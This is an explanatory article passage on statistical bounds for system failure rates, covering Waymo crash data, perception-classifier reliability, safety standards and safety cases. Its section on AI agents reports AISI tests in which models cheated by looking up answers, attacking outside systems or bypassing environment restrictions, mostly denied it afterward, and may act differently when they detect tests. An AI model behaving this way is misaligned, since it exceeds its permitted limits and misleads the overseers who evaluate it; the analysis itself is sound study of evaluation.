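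Simulated trials can also help bound the real car's failure probability, which is at most the simulated car's failure probability plus the probability that the real car fails where the simulated car succeeds. To bound the second probability, we need real trials, each paired with a simulation of the same situation. If 300 pairs drawn from the operational profile include none where only the real car fails, the second probability is below 1% with 95% confidence.

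If the real car never failed in those 300 trials, they would support a 1% bound without simulation. Simulation helps more when the real car sometimes fails and the simulator predicts those failures. Suppose the car fails in five of the 300 trials, the simulator predicts all five, and a very large number of runs puts the simulated failure probability at 1.7%. The bound is then 2.7%, compared with about 3.5% from the real trials alone. To claim a much lower bound, engineers need other grounds for trusting the simulator, such as evidence that its models of braking and sensors are accurate.

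Another approach is to limit the claim to situations that the data cover. *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle Safety Metric* (Weng et al., 2021) uses observed driving to mark out a region of situations, defined by quantities such as speeds and distances to other road users, in which the vehicle appears to be safe. It then estimates how likely the vehicle is to stay inside that region. In a simple version of this estimate, if 299 independent observations start inside the region and all are still inside it a moment later, the probability of leaving in one such step is below 1% with 95% confidence.

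This is more informative than a single crash rate because it shows where the claim applies. Two vehicles with the same probability of staying safe could have regions of very different sizes. But a small probability of failure per step adds up over a long drive. A regulator would also need to know how often ordinary traffic pushes the vehicle out of its region.

*On the need for a statistical foundation in scenario-based testing of autonomous vehicles* (2025), which Salako and Muhammad cite, argues that scenario-based testing needs a firmer statistical basis for deciding when to stop testing, estimating the remaining risk and making claims about the fidelity of simulations. Passing every scenario in a catalogue doesn't show how often a car will encounter situations in real traffic that the catalogue lacks. If such situations arise on one trip in 1,000 and the car crashes on a tenth of those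 trips, they will cause a crash once in 10,000 trips on average, however many times the car has passed every scenario in the catalogue.

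## What the records of driverless cars and AI agents support

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has driven far enough in real traffic to test several of the claims in the earlier examples. According to Waymo's published safety data, its cars covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The published evidence on AI agents is much more limited, with a few hundred staged runs per model in the best-documented case.

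### Crashes, injuries and deaths

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas and counts every crash regardless of fault. The counts below follow from the rates and differences that Waymo publishes:

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
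|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals use the exact Poisson method, as Waymo does for its own rates, and do not account for uncertainty in the human figure. They are two-sided, so they are slightly wider than the one-sided bounds in earlier sections.

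Waymo's three serious crashes are enough for a firm conclusion because human drivers would have had about 58. Even the upper end of the interval for Waymo's long-run rate corresponds to about nine crashes.

The estimated reduction in serious crashes has grown with each update. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 85%, from a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles. Waymo gave 92% at 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) gave 94% at 220 million. This growth isn't good evidence that the cars are getting safer, because the last three figures all fit a total of three serious crashes, spread over more and more miles. If the rate had stayed at three per 170 million miles, the chance of no serious crash in the next 101 million would still have been about 17%.

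For minor crashes, the best evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Companies must report crashes involving automated vehicles to NHTSA, and until June 2025 they had to include even trivial contact that a human driver would never report to the police. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the description of each incident from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it. The 1,692 records covered 977 separate incidents, of which 736 were usable. Only 159 of these were possibly serious enough to report, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymo cars.

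Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, which gives the following comparison:

| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Per million miles, Waymo | Per million miles, human drivers | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable crashes | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 32% (25% to 40%) |
| No injury | 43 | 0.86 | 2.35 | 37% (27% to 49%) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 19% (11% to 32%) |
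| Fatal | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | Too few miles to tell |

Chance seems unlikely to explain the lower rates for minor crashes and injuries. Deciding which crashes to count is subjective, but Teoh and colleagues included all the doubtful cases, which works against Waymo.

Fifty million miles is too few to show that a fleet has fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. The human drivers in the study were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 33% chance of having none.

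Over 271.3 million miles, the same rate gives six fatal crashes. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, and says it has not driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison. But its figure of three serious crashes includes deaths, so at most three were fatal, provided Waymo has obtained the police report for every such crash. What the mileage supports depends on how many there were:

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper end of the 95% interval, as a share of the human rate |
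|---|---|
| 0 | 62% |
| 1 | 93% |
| 2 | 121% |
| 3 | 147% |

If Waymo's cars had been in no more than one fatal crash, the record would show that they are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but two or three would leave the question open. The human rate is also uncertain, because it comes from whole urban areas and not from the streets that Waymo uses most. If the true human rate were a third lower, even one fatal crash would leave the question open.

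Waymo may soon have driven enough miles to show whether its fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. It drives about 4 million miles a week, so if its fleet has had two fatal crashes so far, it would need about three more months without another. If the fleet has had three, it would need about seven. Showing that fatal crashes are at least 80% rarer than for human drivers would take much longer, because it would require about 840 million miles without one.

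### Which human drivers?

Waymo and the Insurance Institute both find large reductions, but they use different benchmarks for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the Institute's is 1.27. Across all areas, the benchmarks are 3.77 and 1.49.

The benchmarks differ for two main reasons. Waymo assumes that human drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes and raises its benchmark to compensate. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. The Institute uses police records for the whole urban area without either adjustment.

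Both adjustments are reasonable, but they change the result considerably. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be 74%. Against the Institute's benchmark, it would be 55%, and the reduction in San Francisco would fall from 90% to 47%. That last comparison is unfair to Waymo, whose count includes alleged injuries that nobody reported to the police. Waymo still has a lower rate of injury crashes in every version, so the claim that its cars injure people less often is much better supported than the 82% figure.

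Confusing crashes with crashed vehicles can also distort the comparison. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the rate of crashed vehicles is the right benchmark. An analyst who used the crash rate instead would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous relative to the benchmark.

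The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or speeding. Teoh and colleagues say that beating it does not make a vehicle "safe". A sober, attentive driver would be a better test of what is achievable, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. Insurance data allow a partial check. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25 million miles, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for people driving cars from 2018 to 2021, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

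Some of the reduction in injuries is because about half of the Waymo cars in the Institute's 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. But empty cars don't affect how often airbags deploy, and the reduction in airbag deployments is just as large.

Part of the remaining risk comes from other drivers. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. The 40% figure is based on 13 crashes, and its interval extends slightly above the human rate. Rear-end collisions are now the largest group of injury crashes in Waymo's own data, with 88 against an expected 169.

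### New software, new cities and other companies

Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions. It says that splitting them would weaken the statistics, and that a separate review before each release establishes whether the new version is safe. The total therefore describes the programme's history and is only indirect evidence about the software now on the road.

A single software version can drive far enough to check some of its crash rates. If Waymo updated its software every six weeks, as in the earlier example, each version would drive about 24 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have on average about 90 injury crashes, five serious crashes and 0.5 fatal crashes. At Waymo's average rate, a version would have 16 injury crashes, so an update that doubled that rate would probably be noticeable within the six weeks. Fatal crashes are too rare for a doubling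 of their rate to be noticeable in that time.

New cities raise the same problem. In 2025, Waymo (2025) left Atlanta out of its comparisons because the cars had driven too few miles there. Atlanta is now included, and Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers there, in Austin and in Los Angeles. Those three identical figures rest on very different amounts of evidence:

| Area | Million miles | Serious crashes | Expected from human drivers | Upper end of the 95% interval, as a share of the human rate |
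|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 2 | 32.6 | 22% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 10.1 | 37% |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 9.5 | 59% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 3.6 | 103% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 1.9 | 194% |

In Atlanta, Waymo's record for serious crashes is compatible with a rate almost twice the human one. Its rate of crashes causing any injury is already clearly lower than the human rate, with seven such crashes compared with an expected 56.

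Early results from a new city can also look bad by chance. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 3% above the human rate in Austin and 35% to 76% below it in the other cities. But Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles in Austin by then, as Collision Repair Mag notes, and had two reportable crashes. The true rate could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times the human rate.

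Waymo is moving into conditions that its record does not cover. In the summer of 2026 it announced that it was preparing driverless service in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, driverless tests on freeways in Dallas, and a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5. Denver gets a lot of snow, unlike any of the areas in the safety data. By the earlier rule for changed conditions, 271 million miles without snow put no bound on the crash rate in snow.

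Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because US rules do not require companies to report mileage and no other company published enough of it. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless service in October 2023, had 41 reportable driverless crashes in the Institute's data. That would match the overall human rate if its cars had driven 10 million miles, or San Francisco's lower rate if they had driven 17 million. Amazon's Zoox, which also published too little mileage data, had ten possibly reportable crashes, including those with a safety driver. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report their mileage monthly for each location.

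### Popov's objection to treating all miles alike

All the rates so far treat one mile as equivalent to any other. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, argues that this "black-box" approach is a basic flaw, because the chance of an accident depends on the road, traffic and weather, and a car's mix of conditions changes. Popov proposes keeping a separate estimate for each type of condition:

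1. Divide the car's permitted driving into types of condition, such as motorway or city, wet or dry.
2. State a prior for the accident probability per mile in each type, and another for the share of driving that each type will make up.
3. Update each accident probability using only the miles driven in that type. Update the shares using the mix of all the miles.
4. Average the accident probabilities, weighted by the shares.

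In an invented example, five cars drive 500 miles in total without an accident. The assessor expected the most dangerous of five conditions to make up 10% of driving, but it made up 25% of these miles. The expected accident probability per mile then rises from 0.0023 to 0.0025, whereas a black-box calculation with the same starting beliefs would lower it.

The rise comes entirely from updating the shares. If the assessor updated only the accident probabilities, the average would fall to 0.0020. The cars performed well, but the assessor learned that they drive in worse conditions than expected.

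The assessor should draw that second conclusion if the miles came from ordinary service, because they are then good evidence about future service. But if engineers sent the cars into difficult conditions to test them, the mix of conditions doesn't show where customers will travel, and updating the shares would penalise a company for testing thoroughly.

Popov also argues that conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which reports the worst result compatible with a few stated beliefs, is not always conservative. After the 500 miles, Popov's method gives 36% confidence that the accident probability is at most 0.002, while the paper's CBI figure is 54%. But the paper seems to apply CBI incorrectly. The starting beliefs give a probability of 41% to values up to 0.002, and the paper places all of it at 0.001, where a clean record is more likely than at 0.002. The worst case places it at 0.002, which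 keeps the guaranteed confidence at 41%. Another of the paper's CBI figures is higher than the result from a full black-box prior. The CBI theorem rules this out, so a similar error is probably the cause.

Even the corrected 41% is higher than 36%, so the main point survives. CBI takes for granted that future conditions will match past ones.

Popov's method also rests on a questionable assumption, as the paper acknowledges. It treats the accident probabilities in different conditions as unrelated, so a million safe miles in dry weather count as no evidence of safety in rain. The black-box approach instead counts each mile as if the car had driven it in every condition. The truth is surely somewhere between these assumptions, since the same faulty brake or planning software could cause accidents in any condition, but it is hard to say how much safe driving in one condition should count toward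 another.

Waymo's data suggest that driving conditions affect crash rates. Its cars had 0.86 injury crashes per million miles in Los Angeles and 0.56 in Phoenix, a larger gap than chance would easily produce. If the company moved more of its driving to Los Angeles, its overall rate would rise even if the software stayed the same. Human crash rates are also a poor guide to which places are hard for the cars. The human crash rate Waymo uses as a benchmark is more than twice as high in San Francisco as in Los Angeles, but Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile in San Francisco.

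### Measuring how often perception fails

A new vehicle with new cameras has no fleet record, so its makers may want to assess the perception software separately. A *classifier* is a program that assigns each input to a category, such as "pedestrian" or "red light". *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimates the probability that a classifier gets the next input wrong. This is the probability of failure on demand, where each demand is an image.

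The method divides all possible inputs into small cells. If cell i contains a share Opᵢ of the inputs that occur in use, and the classifier gets a fraction λᵢ of the inputs in that cell wrong, the overall probability of an error is

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

An error in a cell that hardly ever occurs therefore adds little, while a small weakness in a common one may matter a lot. The calculation has four steps:

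1. Make the cells smaller than the distance between the closest two examples with different correct labels, so that every input in a cell should have the same label.
2. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell by smoothing out the collected data.
3. Generate random inputs within each cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong.
4. Multiply and add, carrying the uncertainty from steps 2 and 3 through to the total.

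The third step is the main improvement on an ordinary test. Learned classifiers are well known for changing their output after a tiny change in the image, and a test that tries each image only once will usually miss this.

Dong and colleagues tried the method on three artificial datasets, in which each input is a point in a square:

| Dataset | Error rate on test data | Estimated probability of error |
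|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

The estimates are all lower than the error rates on test data, and for the sparse dataset the difference is almost tenfold. This is worrying if the test data represent real use. A likely cause is how the method treats cells that contain no data. The correct label there is unknown, so the method takes a vote among the classifier's own answers. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts no errors there. It would therefore miss consistent errors about things the classifier has never seen, which are the errors that matter most in a new environment.

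The published confidence bounds also need checking. For the main example, the upper bound at 97.5% confidence is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, but the published bound matches adding 1.96 times the number labeled as the variance in the table. If that label is correct, the bound should be about 0.9%.

Real images have far too many possible cells to check, so Dong and colleagues compress the images into a small number of features, estimate how often each combination of features occurs, and test only a random selection of regions. This makes the calculation feasible but still assumes that the collected images reflect real use. They acknowledge that this may be false, because developers usually collect similar numbers of images in each category, even when some categories are rare in real use.

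### Can an image dataset ever be large enough?

In *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue that this problem cannot be solved for most image datasets. Developers typically choose some categories and fill each with pictures from search engines or volunteers. Pictures that are easy to find may also be easy to classify, which would make the measured accuracy too high. Collecting more pictures the same way repeats the bias.

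Their argument uses a formula from survey statistics. Let N be the number of images that could occur, n the number in the test set, and ρ the correlation between an image's being in the test set and the classifier's getting it right. Then

mean squared error = E[ρ²] × ((N − 1) / n) × (1 − n/N) × σ²

Here E[ρ²] is the average of ρ² over possible test sets, and σ² is the variance in whether the classifier is right, which is at most a quarter. In a random sample, ρ is close to zero and the error shrinks as n grows. Goldman and Tsotsos consider a correlation of 0.1 and a test set containing half of all possible images. The typical error is then up to five percentage points, no better than a random sample of 100 images would give. If there are 10²⁰ possible images, that test set would contain 5 × 10¹⁹, more than anyone could collect.

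That example exaggerates the difficulty, because the correlation ρ cannot stay at 0.1 when the test set is a tiny part of the population. For a billion images out of 10²⁰, the formula limits ρ to less than about 0.000003. Even a correlation that small allows a very large error, so this limit doesn't make the dataset trustworthy. The error depends on how the developers chose the images, and the apparent need to collect half the population arises only from holding ρ fixed.

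The argument is also much weaker when the images come from actual use. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that all the X-rays taken at one hospital in a year could serve as a random sample for that hospital, if its X-rays change little from year to year. A taxi company could similarly draw images at random from its cars' cameras. About 300 million independent images without an error would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 100 million, whether there are 10²⁰ or 10⁴⁰⁰ possible images.

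Someone would still have to determine the right answer for each image, and consecutive frames from one camera are far from independent. The sample would also represent only the places where the cars already drive. The warning against convenient datasets fully applies to a new city or camera.

Goldman and Tsotsos recommend examining how a model reaches its decisions instead of measuring its accuracy. This could show, for example, that a model recognises ships by the water around them, but it would not show how often the model fails. It therefore cannot replace a failure rate where a safety claim requires one.

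### How often AI agents cheat

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs or browsing the web. One way it can fail is by cheating, which means reaching the goal by breaking the rules of the task.Some of the best-documented figures come from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability. The models had to find a hidden piece of text without going outside set limits, and nobody prompted them to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model, from which the bounds follow:

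| Model | Cheating rate | Runs with cheating | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 54 | 14.1% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 9.1% | 43 | 11.5% |

If the runs are independent, the difference between the first and last models is probably real, but the differences among the three GPT models could easily be due to chance. The bounds also assume that AISI found every instance of cheating. AISI used another language model to read the records and warns that this monitor may miss some cases, so its rates are minimum estimates. If the monitor caught only 80% of cases, the upper bound for Claude 4.7 Opus would rise from 11.5% to about 14%.

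The main uncertainty is how the model behaves outside the tested tasks, and more runs of those tasks would not remove it. Suppose a model never cheated in any of 25 test scenarios, however often testers repeated them. If the scenarios were a random sample of the tasks the model will meet, the 95% upper bound on the share of tasks in which it sometimes cheats would still be 11%.

A cheating rate also doesn't show what the agent did. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the GPT-5 models mostly searched the internet for answers or attacked systems outside the test, while the Claude models tended to get around the restrictions on their working environment. Looking up an answer and attacking an outside system each count as one instance, although the second is far more dangerous.

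### Right once and right every time

An agent in regular use will meet similar tasks many times, so a safety assessor also needs to know how consistently it succeeds. A test that tries each task once can't measure this. Suppose two models both score 97% on such a test. The first has a 97% chance of success on every task, so it would succeed five times in a row on only 86% of them. The second always succeeds on 97% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so it would still succeed on 97% of them if each were tried five times. Users could avoid the tasks that the second model fails if they knew which ones they were, but the first model might fail on any task.

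### Why agent tests are harder to generalise

A taxi company can count how many of its miles are in rain or at night, but an agent's work has no natural unit like the mile, because users may ask for anything from a spreadsheet to a month of programming. Without an operational profile, an assessor can't convert a test score into a failure rate in use. For example, if a model cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 equally common scenarios, it might be cheating 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the others. The risk would then be close to zero for a customer whose work mostly resembles the other 24, but 10% for one whose tasks resemble that one scenario half the time.

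Some users also try to make an agent fail. Pedestrians don't normally search a car's software for flaws, but attackers can try thousands of instructions on an agent and share whatever works. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. After a success, the attacker will use the successful version every time, so the average over random attempts no longer describes the risk. The earlier forecasts of rare language-model behaviour have the same limitation.

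Developers also replace models quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists hidden malicious instructions much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to take destructive actions, such as deleting data or making unauthorised payments. A failure rate measured for Sol would therefore be wrong for Astra. It is hard to predict from ability alone whether a new model will be better or worse, since AISI found that details of a model's training strongly affect how much it cheats. A new car may keep the old one's brakes and safety monitor, but retraining a model can change its behaviour on every task.

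Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested. Suppose an agent never fails when it detects a test, and fails at some fixed rate otherwise. If it detects 90% of the tests, only 100 of 1,000 clean runs are evidence about its failure rate in real use, and the 95% upper bound on that rate rises from 0.3% to 3%. If it detects all of them, the runs give no bound. The bias could also go the other way, if a model treats an obvious puzzle as a game where shortcuts do no harm and takes ones it would avoid in real use. The assessor can't tell from the pass rate which of these is happening, or how often.

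Records of real work avoid this problem, but only if someone can tell when an agent has broken the rules. A crash leaves damage and often a police report, but an agent that cheats may leave a result that looks correct. The Next Web reports that most of the models AISI questioned afterwards would not admit wrongdoing.

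## Whether the probability can carry a safety argument

A failure probability below 5% would be excellent for some systems and disastrous for others. Before relying on such a bound, a regulator has to decide whether to ask for a number at all and, if so, how low the probability must be, and industries disagree about both.

### What the rules require

The safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508 have separate targets for systems that act only on demand. The standard's 2010 edition recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at SIL 4. An annex lists how much operation without a failure each level takes, and Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the figures:

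| Level | Probability of failure on demand (pfd) | Demands at 95% confidence | Demands at 99% confidence | Hours at 95%, for continuous systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 460 | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 4,600 | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 3 billion |

The annex's hours are ten times those in the earlier table for the same levels, because the table gave the evidence needed to get into each band, while the annex uses the strict end of the band. The annex is only guidance, so a manufacturer can comply with the standard without running such a test.

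Regulators set a much stricter limit, about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, for each possible catastrophic failure of an airliner, but they do not apply it to software. They derived it from old accident records, in which airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, so regulators allowed 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such failures together. They then made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them.

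Meeting the objectives of the aviation software standard DO-178C does not establish a program's failure rate. The committee behind the standard offered no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

Most rules for automated driving set a standard of behaviour instead of a number. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, prohibits the system from causing any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. UN experts have since drafted a broader regulation that requires manufacturers to present a safety case. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a standard that is hard to express as a rate.

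The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles suggests a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. At an average of 25 mph, the US human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the EU limit is nearly three times as strict. Showing that a vehicle meets it from driving alone, with 95% confidence, would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 750 million miles at that speed.

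### How far one passed test goes

A system that passes the 95/95 test with 59 successes in 59 trials has a pfd below 5% with 95% confidence. The table compares that bound with the targets. For the last two rows, each trial is an hour of driving or flight:

| Target | Required probability | How far the test falls short | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1, on demand | Below 10⁻¹ | Meets it | – |
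| SIL 2, on demand | Below 10⁻² | 5 times | 0.7 |
| SIL 3, on demand | Below 10⁻³ | 50 times | 1.7 |
| SIL 4, on demand | Below 10⁻⁴ | 500 times | 2.7 |
| EU figure for automated driving | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 500,000 times | 5.7 |
| Catastrophic failure of an airliner | 10⁻⁹ per hour | 50 million times | 7.7 |

Even for SIL 1, the test has only a fifth of the demands that the annex lists.

Nuclear regulators can accept 95/95 because it applies only once an accident has begun. If a certain kind of accident happens once in 10,000 reactor-years and exceeds the temperature limit at most 5% of the time, the limit is exceeded no more than once in 200,000 reactor-years. An aircraft's flight controls are in use all the time, so their probability of failure isn't multiplied by the low frequency of a rare event.

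### Should software have a failure probability?

Littlewood and Strigini argue that software should have quantified requirements wherever engineers quantify the other risks. An aircraft's total risk is the sum of its individual risks, so engineers can't calculate it without a figure for software. Littlewood and Strigini accept that tests can't demonstrate a failure probability as low as 10⁻⁹, but they say that approving avionics software based on the quality of its development falls "far short of providing the assurance needed".

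In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) gives a practical reason to estimate software's failure rate, even roughly. Suppose a system fails if component C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The failure rates are 10⁻⁵ for C and 10⁻² for the backup. Engineers often enter an implausibly low rate for software, such as 10⁻³¹. Nearly all the risk then seems to come from C, so they try to improve C.

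If the evidence supports only a failure rate of 10⁻² for the program, then, assuming independence, the program and its backup fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times C's rate. Halving C's rate would reduce the total by less than 5%, while halving the program's rate would reduce it by 45%. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is enough to show where to spend money.

Ashmore, who wrote the paper at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, also points out that engineers can test some small programs on every possible input. Ashmore's test system ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags has 134 million possible inputs, and a 32-core computer could try them all at that speed in under four hours. If the program has no memory of earlier inputs and the checking is correct, no sampling uncertainty remains.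 But a fourth 8-bit number would extend the test to 39 days, and a fifth to 27 years.

Ashmore therefore doubts that any standard will require quantification. Engineers who only follow a standard may then miss chances to reduce risk in cases where quantification was possible.

Daniels and Tudor, writing in the journal of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, think that software failure probabilities do more harm than good. Their main objection is that a program rarely has a constant probability of failure. In one example, a program that counts its own executions in a 16-bit variable works 65,535 times and then fails. In another, a program that mishandles 29 February is started on 1 March 2016, runs for 35,040 hours without a failure, and then fails on 29 February 2020.

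The formulas work better in these examples than Daniels and Tudor suggest. After 65,535 successes, the 95% upper bound on the pfd is about one in 22,000. The counting program's long-run failure frequency is one in 65,536, which is below that bound. The bound is therefore correct for the average over the program's life, although it is useless for predicting the next execution.

The leap-year fault is a more serious problem because engineers usually add up the hours from many copies. Ten thousand copies that run for a year without a 29 February accumulate 87.6 million hours, which seems to show that failures happen less than once in 29 million hours. In fact, each copy fails about once in 35,000 hours on average, and all the copies fail on the same day. The critics are right that a million copies running for an hour each are no substitute for one copy running for a million hours. Ladkin replies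 that programs with such faults don't meet the conditions for the calculation, but an assessor still needs some way to recognise them in advance.

### Relying on how the software was made

Daniels and Tudor would rely on development standards and mathematical proof. They cite the safety record of airliners, about 27,000 of which were in service when they wrote. In nearly 30 years, no airliner in passenger service had been destroyed in an accident caused by software that was developed to DO-178B or its successor and failed to meet its requirements.

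This is itself quite a strong argument from operating data. If an average of 20,000 airliners had flown 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the record would cover 1.8 billion hours, and the 95% upper bound would be 1.7 such losses per billion hours. But the evidence took decades of passenger flights to collect, which is what Littlewood and Strigini warned about. The record is also much weaker evidence about a new kind of program than about another program of the same kind.

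European regulators don't fully trust development assurance either. According to Daniels and Tudor, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency told a meeting that it would not accept development assurance as the only protection against an error that disables all of an aircraft's flight controls. The agency set out this position in a draft policy that it never formally issued, and Daniels and Tudor think the research behind the policy doesn't support it.

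Their evidence for proof includes a 2018 trial by a group at Warwick University. Participants looked for 48 errors planted in designs for car software, using ordinary review, an existing checking tool or a proof-based tool from Tudor's company. All three methods found every planted error. The proof-based tool also found one that nobody had planted, and cut the time for one task from 52 hours to 10. The trial is good evidence that proof can save time, but very little evidence about how often the errors that proof misses would cause harm.

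A third group relies on a reasoned safety case, which can include test results as part of a larger argument. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby build the case as a tree of claims, each supported by evidence or by further claims. A test result counts only if the test procedure and the method of judging the outcomes are sound, and the tested program is the one that goes into service. Bloomfield and Rushby add a "side claim", which needs its own evidence, that nothing else could invalidate the test. Reviewers then look for *defeaters*, which are reasons a step in the argument might be wrong.

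They also ask whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. One measure of this compares the probability of the evidence e if the claim c is true with its probability if c is false:

weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

The weight is near 1 for strong evidence and near 0 for evidence that would probably have appeared even if the claim were false. If a brake is claimed to have a pfd of one in 1,000 and succeeds in 59 out of 59 trials, the weight of that evidence is 0.90 against an alternative pfd of 5%. Against an alternative of 1%, the weight is only 0.26, because a brake that bad would still pass all 59 trials more than half the time. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer to grade evidence as low, medium or high rather than calculate such figures, but it is useful either way to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false.

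### From a bound to "safe enough"

Whichever approach an assessor prefers, a bound from trials has to go through several steps before it supports a decision:

1. Define the acceptance region so that every dangerous output falls outside it.
2. Choose trials that represent real use, run them on the final version, and judge each outcome correctly.
3. Calculate the bound on the pfd.
4. Combine it with how often demands occur and how much harm a failure does.
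5. Compare the result with a target that somebody has justified.

Statistics can fully provide only the third step. It can help with the second and fourth by showing how to sample conditions or estimate how often failures injure people, but it cannot reveal a condition that nobody thought to include.

The first step has a poor record. Daniels and Tudor describe several accidents in which software did what its requirements specified. In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway partly because its software delayed the ground spoilers and reverse thrust until both main landing gear struts registered the aircraft's weight. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software pushed the nose down after a sensor failed, as its requirements specified. A tester who compared outputs with the requirements would have counted all these as successes. Even a million such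 tests would have tightly bounded only the probability that the software violates its requirements, not the probability that it contributes to an accident.

The fourth step can greatly change the result. Suppose that one failure in 2,000 kills somebody. The emergency brake in the earlier examples faces a demand every 50,000 miles, so a pfd below 5% means fewer than 0.05 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless car's pedestrian detector might face a demand every mile, in which case the same bound would allow up to 2,500 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 2,000 times the human rate.

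The fifth step requires choosing how much risk is acceptable. A driverless car could be required to be as safe as the average driver, as safe as a sober driver, or as safe as current technology allows. Each standard gives a different target, and trials of the car can't show which is right. The aviation target at least has a published derivation that people can dispute. Regulators skip this step if they pick 95/95 because it is customary.

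### How doubt adds up

The bound on the pfd is one of many claims in a safety case, any of which may be wrong. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked out how sure a company has to be of each claim to be sure of the whole argument. They used part of a published template for arguing that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. In that part, the company claims it could detect a new kind of AI-assisted attack and take the model offline within seven days.

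The claim depends on three others. Monitoring must detect the attack within one day, staff must update the safety case within five days, and the model must go offline within one more. Each of these claims needs evidence and a side claim that the evidence is good enough. Another side claim connects the three, which makes seven components.

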